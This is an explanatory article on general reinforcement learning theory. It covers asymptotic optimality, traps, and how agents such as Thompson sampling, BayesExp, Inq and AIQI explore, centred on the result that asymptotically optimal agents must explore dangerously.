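# Why asymptotically optimal learning agents must explore dangerously

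## What does it mean for a learning agent to become optimal in the long run?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, that shows how well it is currently doing, but it isn't told which actions are right. Over time, it should learn to collect as much reward as possible. Most of the field's theorems concern small, well-behaved worlds in which the agent can return to every situation as often as it likes. General reinforcement learning, a more abstract line of work that developed around the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, drops nearly all of those assumptions and studies what an agent could achieve in a world it initially knows almost nothing about.

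A learning agent is asymptotically optimal if it acts optimally in the end. This is a more modest goal than the name suggests, because it sets no limit on how long the agent takes or how badly it performs on the way. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent with this property will almost surely either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself.

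### Actions, observations and rewards

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network. Its observations are the readings from its cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$.

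A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose its next action based on the history so far. An environment $\nu$ is a rule, also possibly random, that returns an observation and a reward after each action, based on everything that has happened so far. The true environment $\mu$ is the one the agent is in.

Because a policy takes the whole history as its input, one fixed policy can describe an agent that learns, acting one way after a short history and quite differently after a long one. The environment can also depend on the whole history. It can change its behaviour over time, withhold information from the agent, or react to something the agent did a million steps ago. Cohen and colleagues mention an environment that gives no observations and gives a reward of 1 only when the latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of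 the current step. The agent's interaction with the environment never restarts.

The formal model assumes that agent and environment interact only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine in the real world, whose hardware is part of the environment. In the model, the agent never stops choosing actions, so its destruction can only be represented as a certain kind of history, such as one in which every later reward is zero.

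### Discounting and value

An agent that lives forever can collect infinitely much reward, which makes it hard to compare policies. The usual remedy is to weight the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t \ge 0$, with weights that add up to a finite total. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of all the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$, is then

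$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k\, r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

This is the policy's expected discounted future reward from that history onward. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. The difference $V^{*}-V^{\pi}$ then measures how far the agent is from acting optimally.

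The factor $1/\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1. Without it, every agent would count as asymptotically optimal, because the sum of the remaining weights tends to zero as $t$ grows, and so does the value of every policy.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 29 steps carry just over 95% of the remaining weight, whatever the agent's age. That number is its effective horizon, the span beyond which it hardly cares what happens. In general,

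$$H_t(\varepsilon) \;=\; \min\{\,k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

the number of steps that takes in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight. Other discount functions produce agents that grow more far-sighted with age.

| Discounting | Weight $\gamma_t$ | Effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $0.9^t$ | 29 steps at every age |
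| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | grows roughly with $\sqrt{t}$ |
| Power, exponent 2 | $t^{-2}$ | about $19t$ |

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two reasons for allowing discount functions that lengthen an agent's horizon as it ages. The first is that people generally become less short-sighted as they get older. The second is that whether an asymptotically optimal agent can exist depends on how its horizon grows.

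### Beliefs about an unknown environment

The agent does not know $\mu$. The theory assumes only that $\mu$ belongs to some class of environments $\mathcal{M}$. The most important class here contains every environment with computable probabilities, meaning a computer program could calculate the chance of each observation and reward, given the history and the action, to any desired accuracy.

Lattimore and Hutter justify the assumption that our world belongs to this class by appealing to a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is unprovable but widely held, and in this form it is the claim that the universe is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. Leike adds that quantum mechanics and general relativity, as they stand, are computable theories, and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. If they are right, the class includes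 the real world. It also includes every variation on the real world that a program could describe, such as a copy that behaves identically until next Tuesday and then rewards people for harming themselves. These variations cause much of the difficulty discussed below.

Several of the agents in this literature are Bayesian, which means that they keep a degree of belief in each candidate environment and revise it as evidence comes in. The beliefs at the outset are the prior, a weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each environment, with weights that sum to 1. The beliefs after a history are the posterior. By Bayes' rule,

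$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu) \prod_{k<t} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k),$$

so an environment gains weight to the extent that it gave high probability to what the agent actually saw. To make a prediction, the agent averages over all the candidates in proportion to their current weights. This average, written $\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$ at the outset, is the Bayesian mixture.

Suppose a slot machine pays out either two times in three or one time in three, with a prior probability of 1/2 on each rate. The mixture then assigns probability 1/2 to a win on the first pull. If that pull wins, the weight on the higher rate rises to 2/3, and the predicted chance of winning again rises to 5/9.

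An agent that maximises expected reward under its own prior is Bayes-optimal. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI is not, in general, asymptotically optimal. One reason to expect difficulty is that a Bayesian learner comes to accurately predict the results only of actions it takes. Leike notes that it receives no evidence about the actions it never takes, so its beliefs about them can stay wrong forever.

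### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter introduced two versions of the long-run guarantee in 2011, for environments without randomness. Cohen and colleagues use the versions that allow for it. A policy $\pi$ has strong asymptotic optimality if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big) = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

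It has weak asymptotic optimality if the same gap goes to zero on average over time:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big(V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})\Big) = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided that the fraction of its time they take up shrinks to zero. Neither definition sets a deadline, so an agent that plays terribly for a trillion years and well from then on satisfies both. The definitions are hard to satisfy because a single policy has to work in every environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the strong version as one of the strongest forms of optimality in the literature. They use a relaxed form, in which the gap need only settle at or below some small fixed $\varepsilon$.

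Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and action 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3; otherwise the reward is 0. The best policy always takes action 1, and its value is 2/3. In this environment, the strong guarantee requires the agent's probability of taking action 1 to converge to 1, while the weak guarantee requires only that the share of steps on which it takes action 1 converges to 1.

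Suppose an agent takes the worse action on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better one on all other steps. It errs 20 times in its first million steps, and its errors keep getting rarer, so it meets the weak standard. But it fails the strong one because it loses a third of a reward in expectation at every power of two. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, that loss is a gap in value of at least 1/30, and the gap recurs without shrinking.

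Now suppose the agent instead takes the worse action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It errs about 14 times in its first million steps, and with probability 1 it errs infinitely often. Yet it meets the strong standard in this bandit, because value is an expectation taken before the agent randomises, and a one-in-a-million chance of a bad pull barely lowers it. Lattimore and Hutter say that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may explore forever. For agents that randomise, the chance of exploring at any given moment must fade, but they can still explore infinitely often, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem depends on this.

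An agent would keep trying the worse arm of a bandit, even after a billion pulls have shown it to be worse, because the arm's rewards might change. A bandit whose poor arm becomes excellent at step one billion is also a computable environment, and until that step the agent can't distinguish it from a plain bandit, where it gains nothing by trying the worse arm again.

### Traps, regret and the Heaven or Hell problem

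The exploration described so far is not dangerous, because a wasted pull of a slot machine loses only that pull. Exploration becomes dangerous when the agent can fall into a trap, a situation from which it can never again reach the rewards it could have had before, as when a robot drives off a cliff.

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assumption. It typically works with Markov decision processes, environments in which the latest observation, called the state, contains everything relevant to what happens next, and it often assumes that these are ergodic. In an ergodic environment, as Cohen and colleagues use the word, some suitable policy can get the agent from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. (Leike reserves "ergodic" for a stricter condition, on which every policy gets there eventually, and calls the looser one "weakly communicating".)

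In such environments the usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost compared with a reference policy that started from the same beginning. With the best possible policy as the reference, the regret of $\pi$ over the first $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \sup_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $m$, the average loss per step goes to zero, which theorists commonly take as a sign that the agent has learned its environment. If regret grows in proportion to $m$, the agent never stops losing a fixed share of the available reward.

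Two simple environments are enough to show that traps make low regret unattainable. In the version from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The other environment is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a close variant the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. The example appears as early as Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

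Suppose a learner does not know which of Kosoy's two environments it is in, and let $p$ be the probability that its first action is $a$. It has received no information before that action, so $p$ is the same in both environments. In the original environment, the learner falls into the trap on its first action with probability $1-p$. The best policy would have collected $m$ after $m$ steps, so the learner's regret is at least $(1-p)m$. In the mirror image, its regret is at least $pm$. The two bounds add up to $m$, so at least one of them is $m/2$ or more. A learner that always starts with $a$ can do perfectly in the original environment but loses everything in the mirror image, while one that tosses a fair coin loses at least half in both. Later learning cannot lower these bounds, because the learner gets its first information only after the action that may trap it.

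Kosoy concludes that the learner needs prior knowledge, either built in by hand or supplied by a person during learning. Most theorists have instead changed the problem. Some assume that the environment contains no traps. Others divide the agent's life into episodes and return it to the starting state after each one, which is possible in a video game but not with a spacecraft. A third option is to leave the environment unchanged and judge the agent only against what it could still achieve after the mistakes it has already made. Plaut and colleagues place asymptotic optimality in this last group.

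### Optimal from where it now stands

Strong asymptotic optimality compares the agent's value with $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, the best value attainable *after the history that has actually occurred*. If the agent has fallen into a pit, it is compared with the best policy starting from the bottom of that pit.

When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definition of asymptotic optimality, they noted that an agent would count as optimal even if it had pursued a policy that led it into an extremely bad "hell" with no exit, because from then on its policy would match the best one available. They thought this was an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that are not ergodic. Cohen and colleagues likewise describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally".

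A policy can be asymptotically optimal even if its first action is disastrous, as the version of the heaven and hell example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) shows. In both environments, the first action alone decides whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever (heaven) or 0 forever (hell). After that step, the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value is exactly zero, because in heaven the reward is already at its maximum and in hell no action can raise it. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for this pair of environments, including one that sends the agent to hell and so has a regret of $m$ after $m$ steps, the largest possible.

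When mistakes can be undone, strong optimality can also ensure that regret grows more slowly than time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, call an environment recoverable if an agent that follows even the worst policy for a long time, then switches to the best, gets nearly the same value from then on as if it had followed the best policy all along. In a recoverable environment, the regret result holds if the agent's discount function is always positive and never increasing, and its horizon grows more slowly than time. A somewhat weaker guarantee than strong optimality is enough for their proof. Recoverability is a demanding condition under geometric discounting, however, because the agent's horizon never lengthens and the environment must therefore allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on. Even some environments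 without traps are not recoverable in this sense.

Cohen and colleagues describe asymptotic optimality as a much weaker result than low regret. They are right as far as traps are concerned, because an agent with low regret does about as well as was possible from the beginning, while an asymptotically optimal agent eventually does only about as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. But low regret does not always imply strong asymptotic optimality. The agent that errs at every time step that is a power of two has regret that grows only logarithmically, yet it never becomes strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues make this point with the same schedule, on a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0 and 1.

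Agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps if there are any. Kosoy goes further and remarks that algorithms built to do well across episodes, in sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues showed that asymptotic optimality is also enough to doom an agent, so the danger is not limited to those more ambitious designs. Asymptotic optimality is about as lax as a standard can be about traps, since past disasters don't count against the agent and there is no date by which it must have learned anything.

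## Which agents reach this guarantee, and how do they explore?

Lattimore and Hutter defined strong asymptotic optimality in 2011 and proved in the same paper that no agent with a deterministic policy can achieve it in every computable environment. Whether any agent could remained an open question until 2019, when *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter) presented one that succeeds because it explores at random. The 2011 proof shows how much an agent must explore to be strongly asymptotically optimal. The agents described below differ mainly in how they do this exploration.

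### Why a deterministic agent fails

Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an agent with two actions, up and down, whose only feedback is its reward. In the environment $\mu$, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0, so the best attainable value is 1/2. If a deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment, its value in $\mu$ must converge to 1/2, which limits how long it can keep choosing down. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next three steps carry 27% of the remaining discount weight, so an agent about to choose down three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36. After some step $T$, it therefore never chooses down three times in a row again.

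Now take an environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ until step $T$. From then on, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, except that the third down in a row and every later down give 1. Because the agent's policy is deterministic and its history in $\nu$ is the same as in $\mu$, it makes the same choices in both. It therefore never reaches the third down, and its value never rises above 1/2. An agent that took down on every step would receive 0 twice and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.81.

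For other discount functions, the run must be long enough to account for a quarter of the remaining weight. The agent's value is then at least 1/4 below the optimum at every step after $T$. The discount function must be computable so that $\nu$ is too. The policy need not be, because $T$ is a single number that a program for $\nu$ can contain, whatever rule produced it. AIXI is deterministic, so the result applies to it. Kim and Lee add that, for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, a deterministic policy also fails the relaxed guarantee that allows the gap to settle at $\varepsilon$.

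The proof needs infinitely many environments, since for every $T$ there must be one whose hidden reward begins later. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, showed that a deterministic agent can succeed in a finite class of deterministic environments. Their agent assumes it is in the remaining environment with the highest achievable value, and follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it. If no observation does, the agent achieves the value it expected, which is at least the optimal value in the true environment. Each contradiction eliminates an environment, so there can be only finitely many. With ten environments and $\gamma = 0.9$, their bound guarantees that the agent's value falls short of the optimum by more than a tenth of the maximum value on at most 230 steps.

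### Computability and far-sightedness

Lattimore and Hutter proved two more impossibility results, and both apply even to the weak guarantee. The first is that no computable deterministic policy can meet it. Given such a policy, one can write an environment that runs the policy's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent always receives 0, while the best attainable value is 1. Cohen and colleagues note that, for the strong guarantee, a simple modification extends the argument to policies that randomise. So no computer could exactly run an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, and this includes Cohen and colleagues' own agent.

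Lattimore and Hutter thought this less damaging than it looks. The environment that defeats a policy is about as complex as the policy and is built to oppose it, and the world does not generally seem to be adversarial in that way. The obstacle can also disappear for smaller classes of environments. For example, a computer with a source of random numbers could run their weakly optimal policy for deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

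Their other result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under the discount weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, which are close to the power discounting described earlier. Under these weights, an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. To rule out a hidden reward, an agent of age $t$ would sometimes have to explore without a break until age $2t$. If it keeps doing this, it spends a fixed share of its life exploring, and its average value never converges to the optimum. If it stops, it misses the higher reward in some environment where only such a stretch of exploration unlocks it.

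### How chance gets round the proof

A random policy can get around the up/down construction because there need not be a step $T$ after which the agent stops trying runs of down. It can keep some chance of a run at every step while letting that chance shrink toward zero. Suppose it takes down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Its value in $\mu$ converges to 1/2. The chance of three downs in a row around step $t$ is about $1/t$. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent completes infinitely many runs with probability 1, and in $\nu$ it would find the hidden reward.

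The probability of choosing down must not fall too quickly. If the agent chose down with probability $1/t$, the chance of a run of three would be about $1/t^3$. Those chances have a finite sum, so the agent would complete only finitely many runs. The agent must also decide again at each step. If it tossed one coin and committed to all three downs, its value would be well below the optimum every time it began a run, however rare the runs became.

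A fading exploration schedule fixed in advance still isn't enough for every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability $1/t$ may never learn about a feature that is visible only once every $2^t$ steps. Suppose that up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, except that taking down on step 2, 4, 8, 16 or any later power of two makes the reward 1 on every step afterward. An agent that normally prefers up and takes down with probability $1/t$ will, on average, take down on only one of these special steps in its whole life, since $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$. The chance that it never does so is about 29%. In that case, the gap between its value and the optimum returns to about 1/2 at every power of two.

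Even a schedule that fades slowly to zero fails if the door appears at steps spaced far enough apart. If the probability of exploring falls like $1/\log t$, the agent tries the door infinitely often when it appears at powers of two. But the agent may never try it if the door appears only on steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. Simple schedules work in small Markov decision processes because the same states keep coming back. In a general environment, the agent can either explore according to what it still has to learn, or explore at a rate that never fades and accept a permanent loss in performance.

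### What each agent achieves

The weak guarantee is easier to reach because it allows errors that affect only a vanishing share of the agent's time, such as an error that matters only at powers of two. Lattimore and Hutter built a policy that meets it in all deterministic computable environments, under geometric discounting. The agent keeps a fixed list of environments and acts as though the first one consistent with its history were true. At step $n$ it begins a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$, choosing its actions uniformly at random for about $\log n$ steps. If its current model is wrong in a way that reduces its reward for more than a vanishing share of its time, infinitely many bursts begin when the error matters. Eventually one burst matches the optimal policy by chance for a whole horizon, which exposes the error. With two actions and a horizon of 30 steps, this takes about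 a billion attempts on average.

Leike and colleagues use another kind of convergence, *asymptotic optimality in mean*:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0.$$

Optimality in mean permits serious mistakes forever, provided that the probability of being in the middle of one at step $t$ goes to zero. It neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. The agent from the previous section that errs at every power of two is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. Now suppose an agent divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and wastes the whole of the $k$th block with probability $1/k$. The probability that it is wasting step $t$ goes to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But it wastes infinitely many blocks, and by the end of each one it has spent half of its steps so far on that single mistake, so it is not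 weakly optimal.

| Agent | Guarantee proved | Environments covered | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's policy | Weak | All deterministic computable ones | Geometric |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | None beyond a finite total |
| BayesExp | Weak | Countable classes, randomness allowed | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Strong | Any countable class, with a prior of finite entropy | Horizon stays bounded |
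| AIQI | Strong to within $\varepsilon$ | Classes that meet a grain-of-truth condition | Geometric or faster |

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling began in 1933 as a method for bandits. In Leike and colleagues' general version, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The horizon is $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero, so it covers a growing share of the agent's future reward.

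With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and following its optimal policy. The agent thereby learns what rewards that policy earns. If another policy would earn more in a false environment, the agent eventually draws that environment too, tries the policy and learns what it actually earns. In the end, nearly all the posterior weight is on environments whose optimal policies also do well in the true one.

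Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is optimal in mean, but left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal in both of their papers and cite that 2016 proof. The difference matters because their theorems on destruction concern strong and weak optimality, and optimality in mean implies neither.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In the counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward, but the agent can never rule out environments in which, from some future step onwards, taking it twice in a row leads to a reward of 1. The agent therefore occasionally samples such an environment and tries the second action. After one step, it would do best to switch back to the first action, but it has committed to the sampled environment's policy for a whole horizon, so it takes the second action again. With $\gamma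 = 0.9$, its value after that first step is at least 0.045 below the optimum, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expected that sampling a new environment at every step could restore strong optimality, but only under strong assumptions about discounting.

### Information gain and BayesExp

A Thompson sampling agent explores only by following policies that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible. BayesExp and Inq look for information directly. They measure what an observation teaches by how far it shifts the agent's beliefs. If the agent has the history $h_{<t}$ and then experiences $h'$, its information gain is

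$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise.

The slot machine from the previous section pays out either two times in three or one time in three, and the agent starts with equal weight on each rate. A win moves the weights from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3, and a loss does the reverse. Either way, the agent gains 0.08 bits of information. Once it has put 99% of its weight on one rate, it can expect to gain only about 0.003 bits from another pull.

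The agent can't know in advance which way its beliefs will move, but it can calculate how far they will move on average. This expected information gain equals the average divergence between each environment's predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the posterior. It is large when environments the agent finds plausible predict different outcomes for a plan. An agent that maximises expected information gain is called a knowledge-seeking agent. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), it differs from a Bayes-optimal agent only in using this quantity instead of reward as its utility.

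BayesExp alternates between seeking reward and seeking information. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo of these agents, describes it as tracking both the best expected reward and the largest expected information gain over its horizon. If the expected information gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for a full horizon of $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Leike credits the design to Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis.

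BayesExp is weakly optimal because its bursts of exploration become rarer, and between them it has little left to learn about any plan within its horizon. But it completes every burst it starts, and even a very late burst can keep the agent's value far below the optimum until the burst ends. The weak guarantee allows these temporary drops.

### Inq and its expeditions

Cohen and colleagues named their strongly optimal agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It too seeks information, but it never commits to doing so for more than one step. It explores using expeditions, which are $m$-step plans that specify an action for everything that might happen along the way. At each step $t$, Inq proceeds as follows.

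1. It works out the Bayes-optimal action.
2. For every length $m$, and for every $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, it finds the $m$-step expedition that looked most informative $k$ steps ago, and the action that this expedition prescribes now.
3. It takes that action with a probability $\rho(h_{<t},m,k)$ that is proportional to the information the expedition was expected to yield when it began. The constant of proportionality is called $\eta$, and the probability is capped at $1/(m^2(m+1))$.
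4. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The cap keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. One-step expeditions can take up at most 1/2, two-step expeditions 1/6, three-step expeditions 1/12, and so on.

Inq includes expeditions that began in the past because it needs some chance of finishing them. To complete an $m$-step expedition on purpose, it must choose that expedition in a new random draw on each of $m$ consecutive steps. For three steps, with $\rho$ at its maximum of 1/36, the chance is about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if an agent had to finish long expeditions once it started them, its value would plummet infinitely often, as it does for Thompson sampling in the counterexample.

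Inq also handles the door that appears only at powers of two. Suppose it gives this door a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise believes that down is worthless. If it takes down at a power of two, the reward shows whether the door exists, so the expected information gain is about 0.011 bits. With $\eta = 1$, Inq therefore tries down with a probability of at least 1% at step 4, and still does at step $2^{50}$ if it has not tried before. On the steps in between, a one-step expedition would give it no information, so it explores there only as part of longer expeditions that include a power of two.

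### Why the exploration fades

An agent can't expect to learn more than it initially doesn't know. The entropy of its prior,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)},$$

measures this initial uncertainty. For the slot machine it is 1 bit, so no series of pulls, however long, can have a total expected gain of more than 1 bit. With infinitely many environments the entropy can be infinite. Inq's prior gives each environment a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The small extra $\varepsilon$ is there to make the entropy finite.

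If Inq kept up a fixed probability of exploring by some $m$-step expedition, it would complete such expeditions infinitely often. By the rule for $\rho$, it would also expect to learn at least a fixed amount from each one, and the total would exceed any finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues turn this into a bound,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t}\rho(h_{<t},m,0)^{m+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

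The $m$ in the exponent comes from the chance of completing the expedition, and the extra 1 comes from the information expected from it. The prior weight $w(\mu)$ appears because the entropy limits what Inq learns on average across all the environments it considers possible, and the true environment has only weight $w(\mu)$ in that average. Since the sum is finite, $\rho$ goes to zero with probability 1, and so does Inq's total probability of exploring.

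The proof must also show that Inq does not stop exploring before it has learned enough. Suppose the mixture's predictions for some $m$-step plan kept differing from the true environment's by a fixed amount. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive level, so the expected information gain would not go to zero, and neither would $\rho$. Since $\rho$ does go to zero, Inq's predictions must become accurate for all plans of any fixed length, including plans it almost never carries out. The Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq nearly always follows it.

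This last step requires the agent's horizon to be bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. If the horizon kept growing, it might grow faster than the range over which the agent predicts accurately. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof.

### Inq in a gridworld

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq in *AIXIjs*, comparing it with Thompson sampling and BayesExp. Each agent searched a square grid for the dispenser, a single cell that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered it. The researchers used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells and averaged the results over 50 runs. The discount factor was 0.99 and $\eta$ was 1. The agents planned six steps ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a plan's value by simulating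 possible futures, and they simulated 600 futures per decision. Planning only six steps ahead also limited Inq's expeditions to that length.

On the small grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the large one, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the six-step limit explains the difference. When the Thompson sampling agent draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, it finds no reward within reach and moves at random, while the other two always have a reason to visit new cells.

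The experiment shows that an agent can use inquisitiveness in practice when it has a small set of models to choose between. It can't confirm strong optimality, because that guarantee is about behavior in the limit. BayesExp, which has only the weak guarantee, did equally well. The grids contained no traps, though Cohen, Catt and Hutter later tested these agents in a grid with traps.

### AIQI, an agent without a model of the world

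Every agent described so far keeps explicit models of its environment. Most practical reinforcement learning agents instead directly estimate each action's Q-value, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the agent's usual policy afterwards. Kim and Lee were the first to prove that a model-free agent like this can be asymptotically optimal in general environments, up to a small error. They call their agent AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction.

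AIQI is a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are about its own returns. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. It takes the action with the highest predicted return with probability $1-\tau$, and otherwise picks an action at random. Because it learns the true return only $H$ steps later, it uses $N \ge H$ predictors in rotation, so that each receives the true outcome of its last prediction before it makes another.

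Because AIQI's exploration rate $\tau$ never changes, it will try the door at powers of two infinitely often, as it will any other recurring opportunity, without having to judge where it can find information. But it also never stops making random moves, so its value need not converge all the way to the optimum. Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some settings eventually keep the gap at or below $\varepsilon$, up to an arbitrarily small margin, with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their conditions require an exploration rate of at most 1 in 1,000, returns rounded to at least 1,000 levels, a return horizon of 66 steps and at least 104 predictors.

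The proof also relies heavily on the constant rate. As AIQI gathers evidence, its predictions become accurate for the kinds of history it produces. Since it takes every action with probability at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, it has a fixed minimum chance of carrying out any short plan, so its predictions become accurate for those plans too. It then nearly always picks an action that is close to the best, given how it will behave afterwards. Doing this at every step brings the whole policy close to the optimum.

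The guarantee holds only if AIQI's predictors have a *grain of truth*, meaning that each of its mixtures includes a predictor that gives the correct probabilities of its returns. Without such a predictor, a Bayesian mixture can't be relied on to learn those probabilities. The corresponding assumption is simple for an agent that models its environment, because the environment follows the same rule whatever the agent believes. But AIQI's returns depend on its later actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on its candidate predictors, so changing the candidates changes the behaviour they have to predict. Including all computable predictors isn't enough, because an agent that averages over all of them isn't computable itself, so its returns need not follow a computable rule.

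Kim and Lee use an existing solution, a reflective oracle, which is an idealised device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose the candidates are all the predictors that a program could estimate with the oracle's help. If a program of this kind could also estimate the environment, then the candidates include the correct predictor of AIQI's returns. This requires AIQI to be able to break ties at random.

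Kim and Lee use the same method of proof to repair an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that models both its environment and its own behaviour. Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023, but the original proof of its optimality relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They show that it comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal without those assumptions if it, too, explores at a constant rate.

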